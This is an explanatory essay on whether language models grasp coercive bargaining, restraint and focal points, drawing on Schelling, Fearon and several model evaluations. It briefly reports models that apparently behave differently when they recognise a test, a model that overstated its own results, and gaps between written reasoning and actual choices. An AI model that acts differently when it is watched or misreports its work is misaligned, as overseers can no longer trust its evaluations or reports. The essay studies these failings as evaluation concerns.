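# Do language models understand tacit bargaining, restraint and deliberate ambiguity?

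## How states bargain with threats, and how models are tested

In coercive bargaining, each side can hurt the other and uses that power to influence what the other does. A state bargains this way when it masses troops on a border while its diplomats discuss a treaty, and so does the neighbour that calls up its reserves in reply. Much of this bargaining is tacit, meaning that the two sides reach or adjust an understanding through actions and expectations, without an explicit offer or agreement. Large language models, programs trained on text that answer in text, are relevant because governments may turn to them for advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), an experiment with models in simulated nuclear crises, reports that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are already exploring AI as an aid to crisis decisions.

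### Threats as a form of bargaining

The standard account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that most conflicts are bargaining situations, because what one side can gain depends on what the other chooses to do. He treated pure conflict, in which the two sides' interests are completely opposed, as a special case that rarely arises outside a war of extermination. Adversaries usually share at least an interest in not wrecking what they both value. He compared this with a labour dispute, where a strike does not succeed if it ruins the employer and may succeed without ever taking place.

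In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling separated coercion from brute force. Brute force takes or holds something, and only the enemy's strength matters. Coercion gets the enemy to hand it over, so the enemy's wants and fears matter too. One of his examples is the "come-along" hold. A blow can disable a man, but making him walk to jail requires a painful grip that eases as long as he walks. Coercion can work only if giving in is less bad for the victim than the threatened pain, and the victim believes that giving in will avert that pain. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, many military professionals dislike this idea. They think an enemy is someone to fight, and relying on the enemy's cooperation conflicts with their wish to keep the initiative.

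Deterrence means threatening a rival to keep it from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling proposed, means threatening a rival to make it act or stop acting. Schelling explained the difference with two cars in the book's next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*. A driver who parks across a road deters, because he can sit and wait while the other driver decides whether to collide. A driver who wants the parked car out of the way has a harder job, because he must approach too fast to stop but still leave the other driver enough time to move.

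Compellence therefore needs a deadline, which deterrence does not. It also needs a clear statement of how much is enough, since "go back" doesn't specify how far. Both kinds of threat include a promise not to punish the side that complies. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the other person believes that standing still is safe. In deterrence, each day without punishment confirms that promise. A state that gives up a province under threat has no such record to rely on, and it may reasonably fear a demand for a second. Real cases can mix the two. When President Kennedy sent the fleet to "quarantine" Cuba in 1962, he wanted Soviet behaviour to change, but the ships took up position and waited, as they would in deterrence. The Soviet government had about two days to decide whether its steamers would seek a collision.

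Whether a threat works depends on resolve, which is how much loss or risk a side will accept rather than give way. A rival cannot observe resolve directly. *The Strategy of Conflict* lists several ways to make a threat more believable despite this, such as staking national honour on it. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026), a mathematical treatment of deterrence, also treats uncertainty about the opponent's resolve as central to how deterrence works.

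### Why war happens although a settlement would be cheaper

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be a deal that leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from finding it. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, say a strip of territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and the war inflicts losses of *a* on A and *b* on B, in the same units as the prize. Fighting is then worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, an interval called the bargaining range.

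If A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, then war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B, and both prefer any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75. This range is 0.25 wide, the sum of the two costs. A stronger army on either side shifts the range but does not close it. Fearon measures costs relative to what a side stands to gain, so a state that cares a great deal about the territory has a low cost, which is one way to quantify high resolve.

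The result rests on three assumptions, which Fearon defended as mild: there is one true probability of victory, leaders do not take risks for their own sake, and the prize can be divided. The last looks the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon conceded that nobody in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War would have proposed alternating kings, but he argued that states can usually pay each other or trade one issue against another. Powell (2006) argued that indivisible prizes are a case of the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later have reason to break it. Fearon had already named commitment problems as one of the two main reasons rational states go to war.

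The other route to war is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it, and most of what follows about signals depends on it. Let A make a single demand that B can accept or fight. If A knows that B's cost of war is 0.15, it demands 0.75 and B accepts. Suppose instead that A knows only that B's cost is either 0.15 or 0.35. B will accept a demand of 0.75 in either case. It will accept 0.95 if its cost is 0.35, but if its cost is 0.15 it will fight, and the war is worth 0.5 to A. If A thinks the higher cost has a two-in-three chance, demanding 0.95 is worth 0.80 on average, which is more than 0.75, so a rational A makes that demand and accepts a one-in-three chance of a war that both sides could have avoided.

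B cannot convince A that its cost is 0.15 just by saying so, because a B whose cost is 0.35 would say the same thing. Such a statement is cheap talk, a message that anyone can send without penalty and that binds nobody, and Fearon showed that in his model it does not change the risk of war. His historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's envoy on the 21st that his country would not stand for military action against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have given it even if it had been bluffing. It made little impression in Berlin, where Secretary of State Jagow had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

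States also hide their strength, so they may disagree about who would win. If A rates its chances at 0.6 while B rates its own at 0.7, A refuses any share below 0.5 and B refuses to leave A more than 0.45, so neither sees a split that both would accept. Fearon partly explained the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 this way. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put the odds at even. The Japanese could not correct the Russians by announcing their army's strength, because the Russians had no reason to believe them.

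*War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether any particular war breaks out is close to a coin toss. In the example above, demanding 0.95 is rational even though it leads to war in one case out of three, so the outcome of a single crisis is poor evidence of whether the advice was good.

A state may also be unsure of its own resolve. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) models two sides that keep escalating until one concedes or a random disaster strikes. When the sides are evenly matched, more accurate private knowledge of one's own stakes makes peace more likely, because a side that learns it has little to gain concedes sooner, and one concession ends the confrontation. When the sides start out unequal, better knowledge on one side alone can make disaster more likely.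 An adviser that clarifies one government's interests therefore does not necessarily make peace more likely.

The arithmetic allows many settlements between 0.5 and 0.75, and diplomats rely on practices such as focal points and costly signals to resolve what it leaves open. A focal point is an outcome that each side expects the other to find obvious. If a river happens to leave A with 0.6 of the territory, both sides may accept it as the border without discussing it. A costly signal is an act that shows resolve because a side without resolve would be unwilling to take it, and it can distinguish the B whose cost is 0.15 from the B whose cost is 0.35. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops and making a public threat that would be embarrassing to drop, and he warned that such acts can themselves raise the risk of war.

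A face-saving exit lowers the public cost of backing down. If A has promised its voters 0.8, it may need such an exit before it can accept 0.7. Schelling compared an enemy with no tolerable way out to a trapped lion. Deliberate ambiguity is wording or conduct intentionally left open to more than one reading. If A pledges to "defend our rights" in the territory, its voters can take this as a claim to all of it, while B can take it as a claim to 0.6. Schelling also counted limited war as bargaining. One move in it is restraint, the choice to use less force than one could.

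### What a model is, and why its answers vary

A model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text, and it writes an answer by predicting one piece after another. The prompt is the text it receives, which contains a question and perhaps background, a role to play and instructions on the form of the answer.

Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a news account of an international scientific assessment, reports that gains in ability increasingly come from this stage. One common method uses human ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the model so that its answers score higher with that program. The ratings shape tone and judgement as well as accuracy. If raters like conciliatory answers, a model may recommend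 conciliation for that reason, without having worked out what the rival would accept. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, that training which ignores disagreement among raters often produces a model that reflects only the majority. Payne lists, among the questions his experiment takes up, whether this kind of training creates strategic blind spots.

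The same prompt can produce different answers because the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws from the likely ones at random. Two runs can differ at a single word and end up giving different advice. Small changes to the prompt's wording also shift the probabilities. Testers therefore ask the same question many times and report how often each answer appears. This variation differs from the calculated unpredictability of a good bluffer. In *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), models played card games in which ideal play sometimes means choosing at random, and the strongest model almost always gave the same answer.

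### The kinds of test

Small games with payoffs are the easiest tests to score. In the simplest, two players each choose one of two moves at the same time, and a table lists what each earns from every combination. The tester describes the table in words and compares the model's move with the best one. Sun and colleagues collected studies in which models of the GPT-4 generation often failed to choose the best move. Those results are now out of date, since Shadarevian and colleagues found that the leading models of 2026 broke even against perfect play on the games that could be solved exactly.

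A model may score well on a famous game by recalling the solution, since the game and its solution are probably in the training text. GENSTRAT addresses this by generating new betting games on demand. The prompt contains a rulebook, and at each turn the model receives a list of legal moves and the information a player in its position could have observed. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) also tries to distinguish reasoning from recall, mostly using one fairly small model.

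The larger limit is that both works rely mainly on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Such games have no bargaining range, so a model can play them perfectly without having to look for a settlement or leave the loser a way out. Shadarevian and colleagues also built a market and a negotiation with the same software, and the models ranked in much the same order there as in the card games. That is evidence of a general strategic skill, but a government could not tell from a ranking whether even the top model understands restraint.

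Free negotiation comes closer to how states bargain. Two players exchange messages and offers over several rounds, and the model has to decide what to ask for, when to concede and how to word it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), another survey, describes work by Davidson and colleagues that set models against copies of themselves and against other models. Even strong models became less stable when the opponent changed, so success against a copy is weak evidence of how a model would do against a foreign ministry. Fluent prose can also mislead whoever does the scoring, because talking well and bargaining well are separable skills. Sun and colleagues, for example, describe a bargaining system in which a separate program sets the offers and the model only supplies the language.

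Multi-turn crisis simulations test models over repeated decisions that carry a risk of war. In Payne's simulation, two models lead rival nuclear powers and move simultaneously, choosing from 30 options that range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts its rival's move, and then chooses a public signal and a private action, which need not match. Researchers can therefore measure the signal-action gap, the difference between what a player announces and what it does, and see whether the rival learns from it. Payne criticizes tests based on single decisions and simple payoff tables because they leave out this build-up of reputation.

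One drawback is the small sample. His tournament had 21 games. Their 329 turns amount to far fewer than 329 independent observations, because each turn depended on the ones before it. The designer also decides what counts as winning, and a move that wins the game may be one that no government should make.

Multiple-choice questions give less depth but more data. The prompt describes a crisis, names the acting state (the country whose decision the model has to make or advise on) and lists the options. A tester can put the question hundreds of times, change one detail, such as which country made the threat, and count how the choices shift. This makes the format useful for finding bias. But no rival responds to the model's choice, and listing the options makes the task easier. A model that picks "propose talks through a neutral state" has only had to recognise a face-saving exit, which is easier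 than inventing one.

Results from all four kinds of test may also fail to predict how a model behaves in real use. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A crisis between two invented superpowers is probably easy to recognise as an exercise, and a model that recognises it may give a real ministry different advice.

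## What counts as understanding a bargaining concept

Understanding a bargaining concept involves at least five abilities: defining it, recognising an instance, using it, interpreting a rival's use of it, and doing all this consistently when the wording changes. A model can have some of these without the others, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the rest.

### One concept, five abilities

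The face-saving exit is one bargaining concept. Suppose two invented states, Arda and Belmar, both claim a reef. Arda's president has vowed on television that the coast guard will never leave the reef under pressure. Belmar wants the ships gone, and neither state wants a war.

Defining the concept is the easy part, because a model can get a definition from any book on diplomacy.

Recognising a face-saving exit means telling it apart from similar offers. Belmar could propose that both sides clear the reef for a six-month survey of fish stocks, offer Arda money for its fishing rights, or promise not to fire on ships that leave by Friday. Only the survey is a face-saving exit. The money makes backing down more profitable and the promise makes it safer, but the president would still visibly break the vow by accepting either.

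To use the concept, a model has to draft the survey proposal itself. It must infer from the vow what the president cannot do in public, then find a reason for leaving other than Belmar's threat. It must also leave the proposal's purpose unstated. A press release offering Arda "a dignified way out" would ruin the exit, because it would show Arda's voters that their president was backing down.

Now suppose Arda moves first and announces that its ships will return to port for scheduled maintenance. This may be routine, a cover for sending fresh ships, or a way for Arda to back down without admitting it. A model advising Belmar has to weigh these possibilities. It should also account for the risk that, if Arda is backing down, a victory speech in Belmar could lead Arda to send the ships back.

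Consistency means that the advice stays the same if the scenario has a border post instead of a reef, or if the briefing says "reposition" instead of "withdraw". The advice should change if the president never made the vow, because the president then has much less face to save.

### Potemkin understanding

Examiners seldom test people on all five abilities. They ask for a definition and perhaps an example, and assume the person has the others. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked when that assumption is justified. They started with human mistakes. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a single well-chosen question exposes the mistake. They call a minimal set of questions that nobody could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept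 a "keystone".

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct one. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if any interpretation a human might hold that agrees with *f*\* on *S* also agrees with it everywhere else. This guarantee covers only human interpretations, so a model might match *f*\* on all of *S* and still depart from it elsewhere in a way that no person would. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham Potemkin villages.

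Their experiment used definitions as keystones. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate an example under set constraints, and edit an example so that it became or stopped being an instance of the concept. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both generating and editing.

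Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classification, a yes-or-no task where guessing is wrong half the time, so that 1 means no better than guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models answered wrongly about 28% of the time. The other two figures are not doubled, so 0.40 there means 40% of answers were wrong.

The game-theory results vary widely. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, misclassified only 9% of the examples. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task. But each model had at most nine of those tasks, and the rules included details such as making every payoff a different number, so a model could fail by breaking a rule like this even if it understood the game.

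The psychological biases are probably the closer comparison for a face-saving exit, because both call for judgement about people. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the bias examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated a valid example of every bias it had defined but misclassified about 31% of the examples it was shown, so a model may be better at using a concept than at recognising it. Three psychologists set the correct answers by majority vote on posts from a Reddit forum, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

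The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the experiment had no human comparison group. The second objection is serious because, without scores from people who had given correct definitions, nobody can say how much of the 28% is peculiar to models, though the critic doubts that people would do as badly. Mancoridis and colleagues did check whether a definition alone was too weak a keystone. When they also required several correct classifications, performance on further questions improved only modestly.

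In another test, models generated examples and then judged them in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its own examples about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. So this kind of incoherence was already falling in early 2025.

### Results on newer models

The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and their failure rates are out of date. In games with a calculable answer, the best models of 2026 have reached the level of perfect play, as the card-game results in the previous section showed. In other settings, the gap between stating a rule and using it has lasted longer.

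In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) applied the potemkin idea to puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. They tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Besides solving each puzzle, a model had to write the rule as a program, judge examples, make a new one, repair a broken one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63% to 89% of a public set of puzzles but passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58%. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of 50 newly written puzzles.

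Part of that drop is expected, because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. Most of the models also ran at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered their scores. These factors don't explain two other findings as well. GPT-5.4 had passed all five tasks on a selected group of 20 puzzles, but when Beger and colleagues gave it ten fresh versions of each, it failed at least one version of 15 of the 20 puzzles. On the new puzzles, models accepted between 47% and 71% of the wrong answers that people had given. An adviser has to catch near misses like these, such as a cash offer that looks like a face-saving exit.

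A smaller experiment, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), used an invented physics in which force equals mass times velocity. Claude Opus 4.7 twice stated the rules correctly and then dropped or distorted one when rewriting them for use. The failure still happens, but five trials per model are too few to estimate how often.

### Reading a rival

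A similar gap appears when a model has to predict what someone else will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) separates recognising what a person believes from predicting how that person will act. On one set of short stories, the small model Llama-3.1-8B identified the mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%, so the model was making a systematic mistake. Its behaviour prediction score rose to 63.2% when the prompt included a reminder of the person's mental state.

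The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) offers three explanations for gaps of this kind. The model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the other person's belief internally without connecting that belief to its choice of action. The effect of the reminder favours the second explanation for at least some of the failures. In the reef case, asking "What has Arda's president promised the voters?" might improve the forecast a good deal, but an official who knows to ask that has already done much of the analysis. Saxena and colleagues tested only small models, and the leading ones may not need a reminder.

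Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?* that even GPT-4 sometimes formed a belief about its opponent and then ignored or altered it when choosing a move. Splitting the task into explicit steps helped but did not eliminate the problem.

Doing well against fixed opponents is also not enough to show that a model understands a bargaining concept. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested models against 240 classic strategies for a repeated game and found that the models did as well as the best strategies, including tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. But the models adapted less well than people when conditions changed, which matters in a crisis because a rival may change its strategy halfway through.

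### Famous cases and recall

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Models were almost certainly trained on Schelling's work, or summaries of it, and on many histories of the Cuban missile crisis. A model asked how Kennedy might let Khrushchev retreat can repeat what Kennedy did, so fluent commentary on 1962 is poor evidence that it could find a way for Arda to back down.

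Researchers still have good reasons to choose famous cases. *From Script to Stage* (2025) uses models to simulate the Cuban missile crisis, chosen for its rich data, clear timeline and traceable outcome. Those features also make the crisis easy for models to recall. Payne deliberately gave his nuclear simulations a recognisable Cold War setting, and argues that it did not dictate behaviour because different models acted very differently within it. This is good evidence that the models were not simply copying Cold War history, though they could still have drawn on what strategists wrote about how such a war might start.

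Contamination has already spoiled a well-known programming test. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the human solution, or exact details of the problem, for some of the test's tasks. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, designed an experiment to separate recognising a test from behaving a certain way. One part adapts a classic study by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a person has to say which lines match in length after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. Bose varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether the task used the textbook lines or invented strings of symbols.

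The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When the prompt named it, the model followed the group in 83.3% of trials on the textbook version and 39.2% on the invented one. Llama 3.3 70B almost never followed the group until Bose named the experiment and also told the model to be warm and cooperative. It then followed the group in 46.2% of trials on the textbook version but only 3.8% on the invented one, which suggests it was recalling the original study. Bose doesn't rule out that the name also served as a hint about what to do.

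The same design would work for crises. A tester could present the Cuban missile crisis under its real names, then move the same threats and promises to a dispute over an invented reef, and check whether the model's advice is as good in the second case.

A model may recognise a game from its payoffs even when the name is hidden. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the game's name and any mention of prison, but kept the payoff structure. In this game, the best known in the field, each of two players does better by defecting (betraying the other) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

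A single word can also affect a model's choice more than the structure of the game does. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four open models play the same game for 50 rounds. When asked for an immediate answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round, although the prompt stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium, the outcome where neither player gains by changing only their own choice. They still cooperated when the researchers removed the game's name or rescaled the payoffs. This consistent cooperation ended when the researchers replaced the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels.

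Two cooperating copies earned 3 points each per round instead of 1, so cooperation was not a bad result in itself. The problem is that it depended on vocabulary. These models are older, but the same problem may appear in newer models and other experiments. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also reports that different descriptions of identical payoffs changed how often models cooperated. Diplomatic language is full of loaded labels, and a model might give different advice depending on whether a briefing calls the same step "restraint" or "appeasement". Separately, advice can vary between runs of an identical prompt.

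### Whether a model needs something to lose

Some people would say that none of these tests gets at what matters, because a model cannot really grasp coercion at all. The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Coercion works by making someone fear the loss of something they value.
2. To understand how such a threat works on a person, one must be able to value things and fear losing them.
3. A language model has nothing to lose and feels no fear.
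4. So a language model can describe coercion but cannot understand it.

Schelling's account supports the opening premise, since coercion as he describes it depends on what the victim wants and fears. The claim about models is plausible for ordinary stakes. A model does not die in a war or lose an election, and the Prisoner's Dilemma researchers just mentioned did not convert points into money because their models needed "no incentive to play". It is harder to say whether a model feels anything at all.

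Bose's work includes some indirect evidence. In the studies he cites, people are about 35 percentage points more likely to continue a failing project if they have already invested in it. In gpt-oss-120B, the effect was practically zero under every condition. He suggests that pride, loss aversion and anticipated regret may have no counterpart in such a test, but notes that a behavioural experiment cannot prove this.

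The answer then depends on whether understanding fear requires the capacity to feel it. Arguably it does not, because an adviser needs to predict what people will do and choose sensibly, and can do both without sharing their feelings. A doctor can treat a pain she has never felt. Human advisers on nuclear strategy have never fought a nuclear war, and many of them would not personally suffer if a threat over a reef failed. If a model reliably predicted which threats Arda would defy, it would be odd to deny that it understood those threats. A model unaffected by sunk costs could even be a better adviser, provided it took into account that they do affect Arda's president.

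The counter-reply is that feelings are also a source of information. A person can imagine a public humiliation and forecast the reaction even in a situation nobody has written about. A model has to rely on what it learned from text, which may describe emotions more neatly than people feel them. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares emotion concepts in people and models. On a measure of how cleanly anger separates from shame, where 1 is perfect, people scored 0.67 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.98. A president forced off a reef may well feel anger and shame at once, and a model that predicts only shame could miss the desire for revenge.

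*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) offers a more philosophical version, describing systems that diagnose a problem correctly but choose ineffective remedies. It compares this to having theoretical knowledge without practical wisdom, and argues that the architecture of language models leaves them unable to simulate what would happen if they acted differently. The description fits many of the failures above, but the explanation is less convincing, because a player that breaks even against perfect play must be considering alternative actions in some form.

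An adviser with nothing at stake may have no reason to be careful. That is a reason to make a person accountable for the decision, but it is irrelevant to whether the model understands the threat.

The argument therefore fails as a proof of impossibility, but it still gives a testable prediction that models should do worst where the outcome depends on feelings people seldom put into writing. Forecasts of how a humiliated government will react would be a good test.

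### Whether written reasoning explains the choice

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Payne's models wrote at length about credibility. Such reasoning sometimes influences the decision. In the experiment by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, Llama-3-70B always cooperated when it answered at once, but defected in almost every round when it first reasoned step by step. Since the only change was the instruction to reason first, the reasoning evidently affected the model's choices.

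A model's written explanation can still leave out what influenced its choice. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside Llama-3-8B, a smaller model that usually defects. They found an internal signal that pushes towards cooperation late in the computation, and they could move the model's choice from certain defection to almost certain cooperation by adjusting it. In the models they tested, the cooperative pull depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". If a model explained its cooperation by the value of mutual trust, the explanation could sound sensible and still omit the effect of those words.

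Written reasons can still rule out some explanations. When gpt-oss-120B followed the group in Bose's experiment, it sometimes stated the correct length and then wrote that it was going along with the consensus. Bose warns that this is "a generated explanation, not a window onto mechanism", but if the model wrote down the correct length, it had not simply misjudged the lines.

A model's claims about its own success deserve less trust. In the experiment with invented physics, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed and overstated its results in at least four of its five trials. A confident closing assessment in a crisis memo is similarly weak evidence that the memo's analysis is sound.

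A better check is to change the fact that the model cites and see whether its advice changes. Suppose it recommends the fish survey and cites as its reason a vow that Arda's president made on television. The tester deletes the vow, leaves everything else alone and asks again many times. If the model still recommends the survey just as often, the vow was probably not the reason for its advice, however well it explained the point.

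## Tacit bargaining and focal points

Schelling's *Bargaining, Communication, and Limited War* (1957), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, analyses tacit bargaining, which is bargaining without explicit offers. Enemies at war often cannot talk, and even when they can, each may fear that an offer to negotiate will look like weakness. To keep the war limited, they have to find limits that both sides recognise without negotiating them.

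### Meeting without a plan

Schelling started with an easier problem, in which the players want the same thing. Two people have to meet in New York City on a certain day, but they don't know where or when and cannot contact each other. Any place will do if both of them choose it. In Schelling's informal sample, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost everyone chose noon. He noted that his respondents may have chosen the station because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut.

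Grand Central at noon was the focal point. To find it, each person has to consider what the other expects them to expect. Guessing where the other would like to go isn't enough, because the other person is also trying to guess.

People coordinate more easily on an outcome that is unique. On one of Schelling's maps, which had a single house and many crossroads, the eleven people who went to the house all met. The four who went to a crossroads each picked a different one, so they met nobody.

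Focal points also work when interests conflict. In another of his games, players A and B each name heads or tails. If both say heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2. If both say tails, the prizes are reversed, and if they differ, neither gets anything. Sixteen of the 22 people who played A chose heads, as did 15 of the 22 who played B. Most of the B players accepted the smaller prize because they expected A to say heads, so saying tails would probably have earned them nothing.

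### How a focal point differs from a fair split, an equilibrium and a convention

An equal split is often focal, but not because it is fair. Schelling told pairs of players that one earned $100 a year and the other $150, and that they had to cover a $25 tax by each writing down a share. Most wrote $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details such as family size and spending habits, most players switched to equal shares. The extra facts don't obviously make equal shares fairer, but they seem to have kept the simple split by income from standing out.

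In the New York puzzle, every possible meeting place is a Nash equilibrium, since neither player gains by going elsewhere alone, so the players cannot use the concept to choose one. A focal point is the equilibrium they can find, even if it is worth less than the others. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten unlabelled levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Two players who aim for a 1-point lever have a one-in-nine chance of matching, for an average of 0.11 points, so both should pull the 0.9-point lever.

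A convention is a solution that people follow because others already follow it, such as driving on the right. A focal point can work the first time a problem comes up. Conventions such as alphabetical order often create focal points, but only among people who share those conventions. Hu and colleagues point out that programs trained by playing with copies of themselves tend to develop private conventions, which fail when the programs are paired with partners trained separately.

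### Limits in war

Schelling's closest analogue to war is a game in which two commanders each want as much land as possible but also want to avoid a clash. Without talking, each orders troops to occupy a line on the same map. The armies clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap. Most players drew their line exactly along the river on the map, and the 15 who ignored it drew 14 different lines. The map's roads were no use as a boundary because there were several.

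A river also gives a retreating army a place to stop. The enemy can expect the army to make a stand there, but if it retreats another mile, neither side has a reason to expect it to stop at that point rather than the next. Schelling thought the same was true of numbers. A negotiator who drops from 60 per cent to 50 can plausibly hold there, but one who drops to 49 looks likely to keep conceding.

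He concluded that tacit limits have to differ from the alternatives in kind, not just in degree. The armies of the Second World War did not use poison gas, by largely tacit agreement. Each side could guess that the other had the rule "no gas" in mind. "Gas only against soldiers" or "gas only in defence" might also have made sense, but each would have raised questions that enemies could not settle without talking.

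In the Korean War, the 38th parallel, the coast and the river on the northern border gave the two sides obvious places to stop. Both sides also treated the line between atomic weapons and all others as a limit. Schelling thought a limit on the size of atomic weapons would have been much harder to hold, because no particular size stands out. (A later section covers where models put the nuclear threshold in simulated crises.) Similarly, a state can set a clear limit by sending no ground forces to a war. If it sends a few, its rival has to guess how many will follow.

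The only limit available to a government may favour the other side, and rejecting it as unfair may leave no limit at all. A government that breaks a limit also risks the two sides not finding another in time.

Schelling's samples were small and, as he said, unscientific. He thought the Korean War and the non-use of gas in World War II were better evidence that wars can stay limited than his puzzles were. The puzzles are more useful for suggesting where to look for the limits. They also leave out that a government may refuse to look for limits because it wants to deter its rival with the fear that any war would be uncontrollable.

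One side can sometimes create a focal point by itself. Schelling imagined two people on a plane. One remarks that if he ever had to meet somebody down there, he would go to the highest hill. If they later have to parachute out separately, both will probably go to the hill, even if the other person thought the remark was stupid. A government's public statement about where it will stop could work the same way, unless its rival proposes a different limit.

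### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far of whether models find focal points. More than 20 models answered two sets of 14 questions that Bardsley and colleagues (2010) had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options, such as five different times in the week.

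The questions came with one of three instructions. Under "pick", a player simply chooses an option. Under "guess", the player tries to name the option that a partner chose. Under "coordinate", both players earn points only if they choose the same option. Aharon and colleagues told the models that their partner in "guess" and "coordinate" was another language model. They asked each model every question 90 times, using three random orderings of the options.

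They scored the answers with the coordination index, which is the probability that two players drawn at random chose the same option. If *n* players answer and *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on are the numbers who chose each option, then

CI = [*m*₁(*m*₁ − 1) + *m*₂(*m*₂ − 1) + …] / [*n*(*n* − 1)].

Suppose ten players split 6, 2, 1 and 1 over four options. Counting each order separately, the six form 6 × 5 = 30 matching pairs and the two form 2 × 1 = 2. That makes 32 of the 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs, or about 0.356. Multiplying this by the number of options gives the normalised index, here 1.42. Players who choose at random score about 1 on average, and players who all agree score the number of options, here 4.

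The table shows average normalised scores for people, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The last two columns give the models' scores with an added prompt about local culture.

| Question set and instruction | Humans | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
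| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from one family matched or beat people in almost every comparison. But when Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama and Qwen families and OpenAI's open GPT-oss family, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions in the "guess" and "coordinate" conditions.

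The table also shows that on the Nottingham questions, the instruction to coordinate raised the human score by 0.98 over "pick", but Llama's by only 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. So most of the models' agreement was present even when they had no reason to agree. They matched because they were similar, which would not help with a partner who thinks differently.

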